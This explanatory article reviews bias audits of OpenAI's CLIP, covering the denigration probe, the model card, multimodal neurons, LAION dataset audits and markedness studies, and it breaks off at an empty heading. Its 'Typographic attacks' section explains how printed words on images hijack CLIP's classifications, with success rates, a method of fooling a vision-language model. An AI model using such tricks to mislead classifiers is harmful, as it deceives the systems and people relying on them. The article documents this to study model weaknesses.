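# Audits and criticism of bias in OpenAI's CLIP since 2021

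## What OpenAI tested and disclosed about CLIP in 2021

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a computer-vision model that OpenAI released in January 2021. It scores how well an image matches a piece of text. People have used that score to sort photographs, search image collections and choose training data for other models. Image generators also build on CLIP. Stable Diffusion, for example, uses a CLIP text encoder to turn prompts into numbers. Biases in how CLIP represents people can therefore end up in systems whose users don't know about CLIP.

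OpenAI published some of the earliest evidence of bias in CLIP. In 2021 it released a test of how often the model gives people degrading labels, a document on the model's proper uses, and a study of individual units inside the network. It did not publish the training data, and for a year it withheld the version of CLIP used in the degrading-label test, so outsiders had to take the test results largely on trust.

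### How CLIP matches pictures with text

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length, so that pictures and texts share one space. OpenAI trained the two together on WebImageText, a set of 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. *CLIP*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, describes the training task as picking which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets was actually paired with a given image. Each round of training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

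Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v*:

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The value is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

To classify images, a user only has to write down some texts, say "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". This list is the label set. CLIP computes the similarity between the image and every text on the list, and the text with the highest similarity is the answer. The practice goes by the name of zero-shot classification, because nobody has to train the model on examples of the categories first. A further step turns the similarities *s* into probabilities that add up to 100% across the list:

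*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ)

where τ is a constant that CLIP learned in training. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole label set, so the probability of any one label depends on which others the user happened to include. There is also no built-in "none of these". Every image gets some label, however poor the fit. OpenAI calls the choice of labels "class design", and most of what it learned about bias in CLIP turns on it.

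### The denigration probe

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest separate account of OpenAI's main bias test. The team had CLIP classify 10,000 images zero-shot from FairFace, a set of face photographs labeled for perceived race, gender and age. They used ViT-L/14, a model with a large version of the image encoder. Fourteen of the labels CLIP could choose from combined FairFace's seven race categories with gender, one for men and one for women in each category. The team added four animal labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan") and three crime labels ("thief", "criminal", "suspicious person"). None of these seven added labels is appropriate for any face, so the test counts which people receive them.

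CLIP gave an animal label to 4.9% of the images, with a confidence interval of 4.6% to 5.4%. The rates by race, as Agarwal and colleagues published them, differ widely:

| FairFace race category | Animal label (%) | Crime label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 |
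| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 |

In OpenAI's tests, CLIP assigned animal labels to roughly one in seven Black faces, almost twice the rate of the next group. It assigned crime labels most often to White and Indian faces, with Black faces in fourth place. It also assigned crime labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

CLIP labels a face "criminal" when it finds the face more similar to that word than to any of the fourteen ordinary labels. This can happen because the link to "criminal" is strong or because the link to the correct label is weak, so the crime column is not a ranking of how strongly CLIP links each group with crime. In another OpenAI test, CLIP picked the right race label for only 58.3% of White faces, so a weak "White" label may account for part of the 24.9%. Agarwal and colleagues did not try to separate the two causes. They also did not print the wording of the fourteen ordinary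 labels, although they warn that wording can change the results.

Age also made a large difference. About 14% of people aged 0 to 20 received an animal label and about 18% a crime label, more than in any other age range. When the team added "child" to the label set, the share of people aged 10 to 19 who received either kind of degrading label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. At ages 30 to 39 it barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. OpenAI had already reported at CLIP's launch that adding the label reduced the rate for everyone aged 0 to 20 from about 32.3% to about 8.7%.

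Adding "child" to the list was certain to reduce these misclassifications somewhat, since an extra label can only take images away from the existing ones. The drop for images of children is more informative, because none of the original fourteen labels referred to age. A photograph of a small child probably fits "man" or "woman" so poorly that "animal" or "thief" scores higher. But the extra label doesn't change the model. The similarity between the child's photograph and the word "thief" stays the same, so a developer who leaves "child" off the list will get the original results.

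Agarwal and colleagues report an odd result for people over 70. The crime-label rate for this group was 0%, yet 10.4% received either a crime or an animal label. If both figures are correct, that entire 10.4% received animal labels. The paper doesn't include the number of people over 70 in the sample, so the result may be noise from a handful of pictures.

In a second experiment in the same paper, the team tested CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress and recorded every label whose probability passed a threshold, instead of only the top one. With 300 occupations as labels and a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. These associations are faint, since an even split over 300 labels would give each of them 0.33%. They would matter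 mainly in a system that keeps low-ranking labels, as some search and tagging systems might.

The team also tested CLIP with labels that commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached "brown hair" and "blonde" more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. It attached only four occupations more often to women: newscaster, television presenter, newsreader and judge.

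VentureBeat, a technology news site, called this work "an OpenAI audit". The word "audit" can mislead, because the company was examining its own product. Five of the six authors worked at OpenAI, and the sixth, Jack Clark, had done the work while he was there. To OpenAI's credit, the paper is unflattering. VentureBeat also stated one result more strongly than the paper did, reporting that high-status occupations went "almost exclusively" to men where Agarwal and colleagues had written "disproportionately".

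### The model card and the staged release

OpenAI published CLIP with a model card, a short document on a model's purpose, limits and proper uses. The card puts every deployed use of CLIP, commercial or not, out of scope. It also advises against undeployed uses, such as image search in a constrained setting, unless the user first tests the model thoroughly on that task with a fixed set of categories. Surveillance and facial recognition are always out of scope, "regardless of performance of the ...". The exclusion of facial recognition mattered in practice because CLIP could identify some celebrities without being trained to do so. When Agarwal and colleagues gave it photographs of celebrities and a list of 100 names, it picked the right name 59.2% of the time. With 1,000 names, it was right 43.3% of the time.

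These exclusions have had little visible effect on how widely the model spread. OpenAI released the code under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hosts the smaller ViT-B/32 version with a copy of the model card and counts 23.7 million downloads in one month. Downloads don't prove deployment, but so many make it unlikely that only AI researchers use the model.

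The model card gives less detail on bias than the research paper. In the card, OpenAI reported "significant disparities with respect to race and gender" in the denigration probe and said the disparities could shift with the choice of classes, but it referred readers to the paper for the numbers. The figures the card does include are more favorable, such as an accuracy above 96% for every race in telling men from women. The card omits the finding that one in seven Black faces received an animal label.

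OpenAI's description of the training data was also general. The company said it had crawled "a handful of websites" and added existing public datasets, naming only YFCC100M, a Flickr collection. It crawled only sites with policies against excessively violent and adult images. It acknowledged that the data lean toward richer countries and toward younger, male internet users, but gave no figures. To find image-text pairs, it used 500,000 text queries, built up from words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each query. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it would not release the pairs. Outside researchers later turned to LAION-400M, a public dataset of similar size whose makers used CLIP to select the pairs.

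OpenAI released ViT-B/32 and a smaller network of an older type in January 2021, two more versions in March, another two in July, and ViT-L/14 in January 2022. In March 2021 it wrote that it was still deciding "if and how" to release the large models. Until ViT-L/14 came out, nobody outside the company could rerun the denigration probe on the model that had produced the published numbers. An outsider who got different rates with ViT-B/32 could not have known whether the model or the procedure was responsible.

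### What single neurons respond to

The probe examined only CLIP's outputs. In March 2021 another OpenAI team studied its internal workings. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined neurons, the individual units of a network, each of which produces a number (its activation) for every image. They studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four versions of CLIP, concentrating on a mid-sized one called RN50x4. Many of its neurons were multimodal, meaning that they respond to one concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The best-known example activates for images of a spider, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

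The team used three methods to work out what a neuron responds to. They used a computer to adjust an arbitrary image, step by step, to maximize the neuron's activation. They searched a large set of images for those that activated the neuron most. They also made images of English words and noted which words produced the strongest response. A person then looked at the results and named the neuron.

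In a sample of 50 neurons, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6%. The same people named the neurons and judged whether they were interpretable, so the 76% depends on how readily they saw patterns.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can also give a misleading picture of what it responds to. For one of three neurons that respond to parts of Africa, the team sorted more than 400 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images with the highest activations contained flags and country names. Medium activations, which are far more common, came mostly from images of people of African descent. Anyone who looked only at the top examples would have called it a geography neuron and missed that it responds largely to ethnicity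 in ordinary use.

Several neurons link groups of people to hostile ideas. In a post accompanying the study, OpenAI listed a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The company called the last neuron unacceptable and compared it to earlier scandals in photo-tagging software.

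Goh and colleagues checked the terrorism link using a whole layer of CLIP rather than one neuron. They fed CLIP pictures of words, recorded the layer's activations and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. After that correction, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a cosine similarity of 0.52, the highest value the team saw for any word that does not contain "terror". The subtraction is needed because all pictures of black words on a white background resemble one another. Without it, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98.

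### Typographic attacks

Because a single neuron in CLIP can respond both to a thing and to its written name, writing the name on something else can fool the model. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. To measure its effect, they took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and printed a short text at eight fixed places on each, altering around 7% or 8% of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if CLIP's top answer changed to the target category.

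Adding the word "trash" to the images caused a simple classifier that the team had trained on CLIP's image features to label 95.4% of them "waste container". "Shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2% of cases, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and a row of dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%. The team had searched for words that work well, so an average word would presumably do worse. Photographs of objects with handwritten paper labels also fooled the zero-shot version of CLIP.

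This weakness comes from how CLIP was trained. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as those on shop signs or book covers, so reading those words makes it easier to match the image to its caption. Nothing in the training rewards distinguishing a written word from the object it names. The neuron behind the piggy-bank attack responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and later stages of the model receive the same signal in both cases.

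### From a neuron to behaviour

The attacks on "waste container", "piggy bank" and "Siamese cat" began with someone examining what a neuron responds to and predicting how the model would behave. The predictions were right, so neurons can be used to predict behaviour, but the attacks' success rates varied widely, from 36% to 95%. Goh and colleagues report no comparable experiment for the terrorism neuron, such as counting how often faces from the Middle East receive a terrorism label. They argue that a neuron for a sensitive topic need not make a network prejudiced, and that one that detects hate speech might even help the model match hateful images with captions that refute them. CLIP's output also depends on thousands of neurons together, and others may cancel what one contributes.

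CLIP can represent a concept without having a single neuron for it. OpenAI staff noticed that the model could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron, so the information must be stored in some combination of neurons. Examining neurons one at a time could miss a bias stored the same way.

The neurons come from RN50x4 and the denigration rates from ViT-L/14, two networks of different design. Nobody has shown that the neuron that fires for dark-skinned people and gorillas explains why 14.4% of Black faces received animal labels, though the two may well have a common origin in the training data.

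Outside researchers later tested whether the terrorism link appeared in CLIP's behaviour. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put each of 374 words, in ten categories ranging from occupations to crime, into a short caption such as "a photo of a terrorist". They ranked FairFace photographs by cosine similarity to each caption and examined the top 100. FairFace has seven race categories and two genders in roughly equal numbers, so a word with no association to any group should retrieve about seven Middle Eastern men. For "terrorist", most of the retrieved images showed Middle Eastern men.

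This design avoids the main weakness of the denigration probe because it compares many faces against a single text, with no list of alternative labels to distort the outcome. Its own weakness is that a ranking always has a top 100, even when the differences in similarity are tiny.

Hamidieh and colleagues also measured the gap between groups as a word's average similarity to one group's faces minus its average for everyone else, divided by the standard deviation over all images. In a CLIP-type model trained on public data, the gap for "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces was 1.05 standard deviations. The crime words closest to the other groups had much smaller gaps, with "felon" at 0.37 for Black faces and "psychopath" at 0.32 for White faces. OpenAI's own ViT-B/32 also associated "terrorist" most strongly with Middle Eastern men. Which group fares worst depends a good deal on the crime words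 tested. In OpenAI's probe, which used three crime words but not "terrorist", Middle Eastern faces ranked third.

FairFace is a weakness in both tests. Its race and gender labels are guesses by paid crowd workers. Its photographs come from YFCC100M, which OpenAI named as a source of CLIP's training data, so CLIP may have been trained on some of the test images, though only OpenAI could check.

Hamidieh and colleagues also examined a version of CLIP that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. It showed less gender bias than OpenAI's model, but it had the most racial bias of the four models in the study and associated Middle Eastern men with "terrorist" more strongly than OpenAI's model did. The comparison is not exact, because the altered model used a ViT-B/16 image encoder and the OpenAI model used ViT-B/32.

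To look for a possible source of such associations, the team counted pronouns in the captions of LAION-400M. Among captions with a gendered pronoun, 69.0% of those containing "nurse" had a female pronoun, and 74.2% of those containing "CEO" had a male one. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this count on WebImageText.

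## Examining the training data through a public substitute

Outsiders who wanted to study the kind of data that produces a model like CLIP had to use a substitute. In August 2021 the non-profit organisation LAION released LAION-400M, a public set of 413 million image-text pairs modelled on OpenAI's WebImageText. By October, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) had examined it and reported in *Multimodal datasets* that it contained pornography, racist slurs and depictions of rape. Whether these findings also hold for OpenAI's data depends on how similar the two sets are, and LAION built its set differently.

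### How LAION built its dataset

LAION began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected images that had alt text, the description a website can attach to an image for screen readers or for browsers that fail to load it. Many site owners leave alt text out or write it to rank higher in search results. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) report in *LAION-400M* that they then dropped pairs whose text was shorter than five characters or whose image was smaller than 5 kilobytes, and removed duplicates. They ran the remaining pairs through CLIP and kept only those whose image and text embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3.

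People set the 0.3 threshold by looking at samples. Schuhmann (2021) wrote in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* that 0.28 or 0.29 had often seemed good enough too, and that the team chose 0.3 to be conservative.

LAION also used CLIP for safety screening. It compared each image with a list of category words, some harmless ("selfie", "landscape") and some pornographic. If the two best matches were both pornographic, LAION tagged the pair "NSFW" ("not safe for work"). If only one was, it tagged the pair "UNSURE", and if neither was, "UNLIKELY". LAION deleted "NSFW" and "UNSURE" pairs that also seemed to involve children or animals. It left the others in the dataset for users to filter out if they wished.

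The team checked these tags by hand on 3,456 pairs and found twelve NSFW images. The tagging method caught four of them, missed eight and wrongly flagged 73 others. Schuhmann concluded that the NSFW rate, at under 1%, was too low to be an issue. But at the sample's rate of 0.35%, a set of 413 million would contain about 1.4 million such images. Twelve cases are too few for a precise estimate, though even half that number would be about 700,000 images.

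### What the auditors found

LAION also ran a website where anyone could search the data. Birhane and colleagues tried ordinary words, and "big", "small", "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) all returned pictures from pornographic sites. The results of such searches included rape scenes and doctored photographs of female celebrities.

The search site ranked images by their CLIP embeddings, which made the results hard to interpret. The dataset might have contained a lot of pornography captioned "aunty", or CLIP might have placed a few pornographic images close to that word. So the team made a second count without CLIP. They downloaded the captions and web addresses for the whole dataset and selected the pairs whose captions contained "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Nun" or "Latina". They then counted how many of these had any of seven terms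 in the caption or address: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and an obscenity.

| Word in caption | Pairs | With a listed term | Of those, tagged "NSFW" by LAION | Of those, tagged "UNSURE" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 (1.4%) | 2,291 (19.4%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 (9.9%) | 863 (31.3%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 (8.6%) | 5,724 (53.7%) |

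The word list is crude, as Birhane and colleagues admit. "Adult" is also a clothing size, so a shop selling nun costumes for adults would count as NSFW. "Hot" is a worse problem because they don't state whether it had to stand alone as a word. If it didn't, every address containing "photo" counted as NSFW, and image addresses often contain "photo". They also give no rate for a neutral word or for the whole dataset, so readers can't tell how much of the 34.1% is background noise. The list also misses explicit images with coy captions.

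The comparison with LAION's tags has a similar problem, because the tags depend on the image and the word list on the text. Birhane and colleagues found many harmless pictures with obscene captions, which an image-based tag would correctly not flag. LAION had marked 62% of the hits for "Latina" as either "NSFW" or "UNSURE", so the two methods agree fairly well there, but it had marked 79% of the hits for "Desi" as "UNLIKELY". Either the tagging failed badly on South Asian pornography or the word list matched many harmless pairs. Labelling a few hundred of the images by hand would have shown which explanation was right.

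The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much pornography the dataset held, but the searches are better evidence that it held some and that searching for everyday words for women returned it.

### CLIP as a filter

Birhane and colleagues objected to the filter as well as the data. They called the use of CLIP to select data for CLIP-like models "data-incest". If CLIP associates some groups with degrading words, a filter built on it may keep insulting captions and discard fair ones. Models trained on the result would inherit CLIP's biases.

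They illustrated the problem with a photograph of the American astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP gave the caption "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" a similarity score of 0.28, and gave one describing "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the American flag" 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold was 0.3, so only the second could have been included. An accurate caption for Barack Obama's official portrait also fell below the threshold, while one calling him an "illegal president" born in Kenya passed.

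The two examples show that the filter can score a false and insulting caption higher than a true one, but not how often this happened among the 413 million pairs. The researchers wrote the captions themselves and stress how easy such cases were to produce, but they don't report how many they tried. In the Collins example, the housewife caption mentions her smile and orange suit, both visible in the picture, and the astronaut caption mentions neither. This may explain some of the 0.03 difference. Changing only the word "astronaut" to "housewife" would have been a cleaner test.

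Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, later tested CLIP filtering on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a web collection that researchers use to compare filtering methods. They scored the pairs with ViT-L/14 and kept the top 30%. Some of their findings support the 2021 argument. Among about 11,000 images in which Amazon's face-analysis software detected a single face, there were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words, and pairs from non-Western websites passed less often than pairs from Western ones. Captions containing "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass if they also mentioned men than if they mentioned women, which is close to what one would expect from the Collins example.

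Other results fit less well. When the team sorted the faces by race, the filter removed Asian faces most often and Black faces least often, although the sorting relied on CLIP. The team also identified 211 sexually explicit captions from adult and other unsafe websites, of which 11 (about 5%) passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. The numbers are small, and CommonPool had already gone through a separate filter for explicit text, but the results suggest that CLIP filtering removes more obscene captions than it lets in. It is much less effective at excluding content from these sites in general, as about 25% of all their pairs passed.

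Hong and colleagues avoid calling these differences causal. Pictures of one group may come more often from websites with good alt text, in which case even an unbiased filter would favour them.

Birhane and colleagues also objected that LAION used CLIP against the terms of its model card. The card lists deployed uses as out of scope, so they write that "one might argue" OpenAI never intended CLIP for this use. They were right to hedge, because LAION was making a research dataset and the card lists AI researchers as the main intended users. Hong and colleagues count building a deployed model from CLIP-filtered data as a deployed use of CLIP, which would include Stable Diffusion because its makers trained it on LAION data. LAION had also warned against real-world use, so the clearest breach of the card came from companies that ignored both warnings. Neither warning was binding, since OpenAI's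 licence for the code and LAION's for the dataset both allowed commercial use.

The 2021 paper also understates one of OpenAI's results. It puts the chance that CLIP gives a Black face an animal or crime label in the denigration probe at about 14%, but that figure covers only the animal labels. With the crime labels included, the share is about 31%.

### The argument over openness

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) defend LAION's project by arguing that companies had kept their large image-text datasets private, so research on them had "pooled" in a few industrial labs. A public dataset, they argue, would let anyone inspect and improve the data. For the same reason, they tagged potentially offensive pairs instead of deleting them. They recommended the dataset for academic research only.

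Birhane and colleagues agreed with much of this. They praised LAION for letting outsiders see what such datasets contain, and they urged large institutions to open theirs to auditors. They also opposed taking LAION-400M down, pointing out that researchers had kept using three other image datasets long after their makers withdrew them. They wanted the dataset licensed only for non-commercial research, whereas LAION had chosen a licence with almost no restrictions. Openness also doesn't help the people in the pictures, who never agreed to be included and mostly didn't know they were.

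### Growth, withdrawal and reissue

In 2022 LAION released a much larger dataset, LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The 2.32 billion pairs with English text form the subset LAION-2B. For English pairs, LAION lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28.

For *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues then tested whether the larger set was also more hateful. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. The language model pysentimiento scored each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and a caption failed if any score was above 0.5. The failure rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B.

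The abstract reports this as an increase of "nearly 12%", based on a cautious comparison of the top of the first confidence interval with the bottom of the second, which gives roughly that figure. The rates themselves differ by about 15%. The absolute increase is small, about 46 extra captions in every 100,000, but it comes to roughly a million across 2.32 billion pairs.

It is less clear that size caused the increase, because LAION loosened its CLIP threshold at the same time, which the study mentions as a possible explanation. The detector also makes mistakes. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the study that also tested models trained on the data, lists some captions with their scores. One caption, a plea for readers to tell a man to "BURN these pants", scored 0.517 for aggression, which was enough to fail.

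In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a report on a search for images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known abuse material, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find further candidates for outside organisations to verify. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the study found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION's filters for such material, which relied partly on CLIP, had missed them.

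LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) checked the old dataset against more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead. It also deleted tens of millions of pairs that combined a high NSFW score with suspicious words. A stricter edition also leaves out most other pornography. LAION complained that it learned of the Stanford findings from the press one day before publication, and so could not act sooner.

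LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of such links and says it refutes claims of many thousands. This goes too far, because fingerprints of this kind match only images that someone has already reported. The figure is a limit on known material and doesn't rule out links to unreported images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the clean-up but wanted developers to withdraw "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery.

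Re-LAION-5B partly meets the request that Birhane and colleagues made in 2021. Users must state their affiliation and agree to research use before downloading it, but the licence still permits commercial use.

### From LAION to WebImageText

None of these discoveries came from the data that OpenAI used, but there are some reasons to expect similar problems there. Both datasets pair images from the web with English text, and the models that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues trained on LAION-400M matched or came close to OpenAI's in accuracy. The similar accuracy shows that the two datasets are about equally good for teaching a model to recognise things, but they could still contain very different amounts of pornography.

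LAION's use of CLIP as a filter may also have made its data more like OpenAI's. A filter that favours pairs resembling those CLIP learned from would tend to recreate CLIP's training set. Hong and colleagues consider this plausible but note that nobody can confirm it while that set, WebImageText, stays private.

The most direct clue about CLIP's training data comes from the model itself. In an appendix, Birhane and colleagues describe unit 1543 of RN50x4, the version of CLIP in which Goh and colleagues studied neurons. The unit responds most strongly to pornographic images and to strings of words such as "erotic" and "virgin". CLIP could hardly have developed this unit without some sexual material in its training data, but a single unit doesn't show how much there was.

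But the two datasets were built differently in ways that matter for this question. LAION drew on Common Crawl without OpenAI's restriction to websites with policies against adult images. It also had no equivalent of OpenAI's limit of 20,000 pairs per query, which *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) explains was meant to stop any term from dominating. LAION's counts for "Desi" and "Latina" are both well above 20,000. LAION also used alt text, whereas the text in WebImageText was usually an image's title and description, according to one of its creators, whom Birhane and colleagues quote.

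The 2023 study of hateful captions found that failure rates for LAION-400M and LAION-2B differed by about 15%, even though the same organisation built both from the same web archive by nearly the same method. WebImageText differs from LAION-400M much more than LAION-2B does, which is another reason for caution. It very probably contains some sexual and stereotyped material, but the 34.1% for "Desi" doesn't measure how much.

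A closer substitute may be possible, since Hong and colleagues mention a group that rebuilt OpenAI's list of queries and used it to collect data. But most replications of CLIP have relied on LAION's datasets, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). OpenAI could answer much of the question without releasing any images by running the same word counts on WebImageText and publishing the totals.

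## Measuring whom CLIP treats as the default person

Anyone can download CLIP, so researchers can directly measure how it represents people. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whose race, gender and age CLIP singles out, and whose photos it matches best with the plain words "a photo of a person". Markedness comes from linguistics. English speakers use "lion" for both the species and the male, and add an ending to make "lioness", so "lion" is the unmarked form and "lioness" the marked one. People do much the same when they write "a female engineer" for a woman but just "an engineer" for a man.

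### Counting who goes without a label

Wolfe and Caliskan ran the 86,744 images of FairFace's training set through ViT-B/32. They compared each image's embedding with the embeddings of "a photo of a person" and three sets of more specific texts. Seven texts named a race ("a photo of a [race] person"), two named a gender in the same way, and nine gave an age range, such as "a photo of a person between 30 and 39 years old". For each set, they counted the person as unmarked for that characteristic if "a photo of a person" had a higher cosine similarity to the image than every text in the set. To keep larger groups from distorting the averages, they removed images at random until the groups were equal in size and averaged the results over 10,000 such draws.

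The count includes both correct and incorrect labels, so a White man whom CLIP matches with the Latino label counts as marked for race, just like a Latino man who gets the same label.

CLIP matched 47.9% of White faces to a plain caption rather than one naming a race, compared with just under 17% of Middle Eastern faces and about 5% or less for each of the other five groups. It chose the plain caption over one naming a gender for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. When the other captions named an age, it chose the plain one for more than half of people in their thirties and forties, but for only 6.7% of people over 70 and under 1% of children under ten. CLIP also began labeling women by age earlier in life than men. Among people in their fifties, it chose the plain caption over an age label for 47.4% of men and 25.3% of women.

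Wolfe and Caliskan then compared White men with Black women to see whether the differences compound. In the race test, CLIP ranked the plain text higher for at least 40% of White men and less than 15% of Black women in every age range. The largest gap in the age test was among people in their fifties, where the plain text ranked higher for 60.8% of White men and 20.2% of Black women. In the gender test, however, the plain text ranked higher more often for Black women than for White men from the age of 50.

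### The same count on other photographs

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, repeated the race and gender counts on three sets of images: the part of FairFace that shows Asian, Black and White adults; UTKFace, also real photographs; and 18,000 synthetic portraits, which they call CausalFace. Its makers used an image generator to produce each face in six versions (Asian, Black and White, each as a man and a woman), keeping pose, lighting and expression the same. The table gives the percentage of faces for which the plain text won.

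| Group | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.2 | 54.1 | 32.6 |
| Black | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Asian | 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Men | 2.9 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Women | 6.6 | 0.0 | 11.6 |

The result for race holds up well, with White faces leading by at least 28 percentage points in all three sets. The lead in CausalFace makes it unlikely that the effect comes from White people being photographed in different settings. The exact share is less stable. Hausladen and colleagues compared the plain text only with the label for the person's own group. This was fewer labels than in the original test, so the plain text should have been the best match more often, but in UTKFace it was the best match for only 32.6% of White faces.

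The result for gender does not hold up. In CausalFace, CLIP preferred the text that left out gender more often for women than for men. In FairFace, it never preferred that text for either, although Wolfe and Caliskan had found that it did for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women, using the same model and dataset and a stricter rule. Leaving out children can't explain the difference, since the original study found this preference for some men and women at every adult age. The most likely cause is that the texts were worded differently. If so, the gender figures are weak evidence about CLIP in general.

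### What an unmarked face means

A face that CLIP leaves unmarked is not necessarily one it treats as typical. Wolfe and Caliskan found that 59.0% of boys aged three to nine were unmarked for gender, more than twice the share for males of all ages. This is probably because "a photo of a male person" is an odd way to describe a six-year-old, so the text that omits gender fits better, and not because CLIP treats young boys as the standard males.

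Something similar may explain the result for White faces. People who caption photographs seldom mention that someone is white, and when they write "white" they often mean a shirt or a wall. CLIP would then learn little about what "a white person" looks like, and adding the word to a caption would barely change how well it matches a photograph. This would fit Wolfe and Caliskan's argument that CLIP picked up markedness from the way people write. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* also links associations of this kind to the training data. But if this explanation is right, the 47.9% is evidence about the word "white" at least as much as about the concept of a person.

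Hausladen and colleagues also measured how similar 100 CausalFace portraits from each of the six groups were to neutral texts such as "a photo of a person". Asian women scored highest and Black men lowest, so White faces were not the closest to CLIP's embedding of a person. An image search for "a photo of a person" would therefore tend to rank these Asian women first. White is the default in CLIP in a narrower sense, which is that adding "White" to a description of a White person does little to improve its match with the image.

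### Self-similarity

Wolfe and Caliskan backed up the count with a measurement that involves no text. Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of images in a group. For a group *G* of *n* images with embeddings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

*s*(*G*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ sim(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) / (*n*² − *n*)

Suppose a group has three images with pairwise similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it comes to 3.6. Dividing by *n*² − *n*, which is 6, gives a self-similarity of 0.6.

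White faces had the lowest self-similarity of the seven race categories (0.573) and Indian faces the highest (0.626). Self-similarity was 0.566 for men and 0.592 for women, and this gap widened with age. Wolfe and Caliskan interpret high self-similarity as a sign that CLIP gives more weight to what a group's members have in common, such as race, and so places them close together.

Differences between the photographs could produce the same numbers. If FairFace's pictures of Indian people cover a narrower range of settings, lighting or expressions than its pictures of White people, their embeddings will lie closer together even in a model that does not encode race. Hausladen and colleagues showed that changing the smile on a CausalFace portrait altered its CLIP similarity to words like "friendly" and "competent" more than changing the person's age did, and that changing the lighting had about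 as much effect as changing age. FairFace has no labels for expression or lighting.

Some of Wolfe and Caliskan's figures are also hard to reconcile with their interpretation. Black men in their twenties, thirties and fifties had a self-similarity between 0.600 and 0.608, slightly lower than the 0.613 of White men in their twenties. Yet CLIP left no more than 5% of Black faces unmarked for race. If self-similarity tracked attention to race, it should have been higher for these Black men than for the White men, so the markedness count is the better evidence.

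### Morphing one face into another

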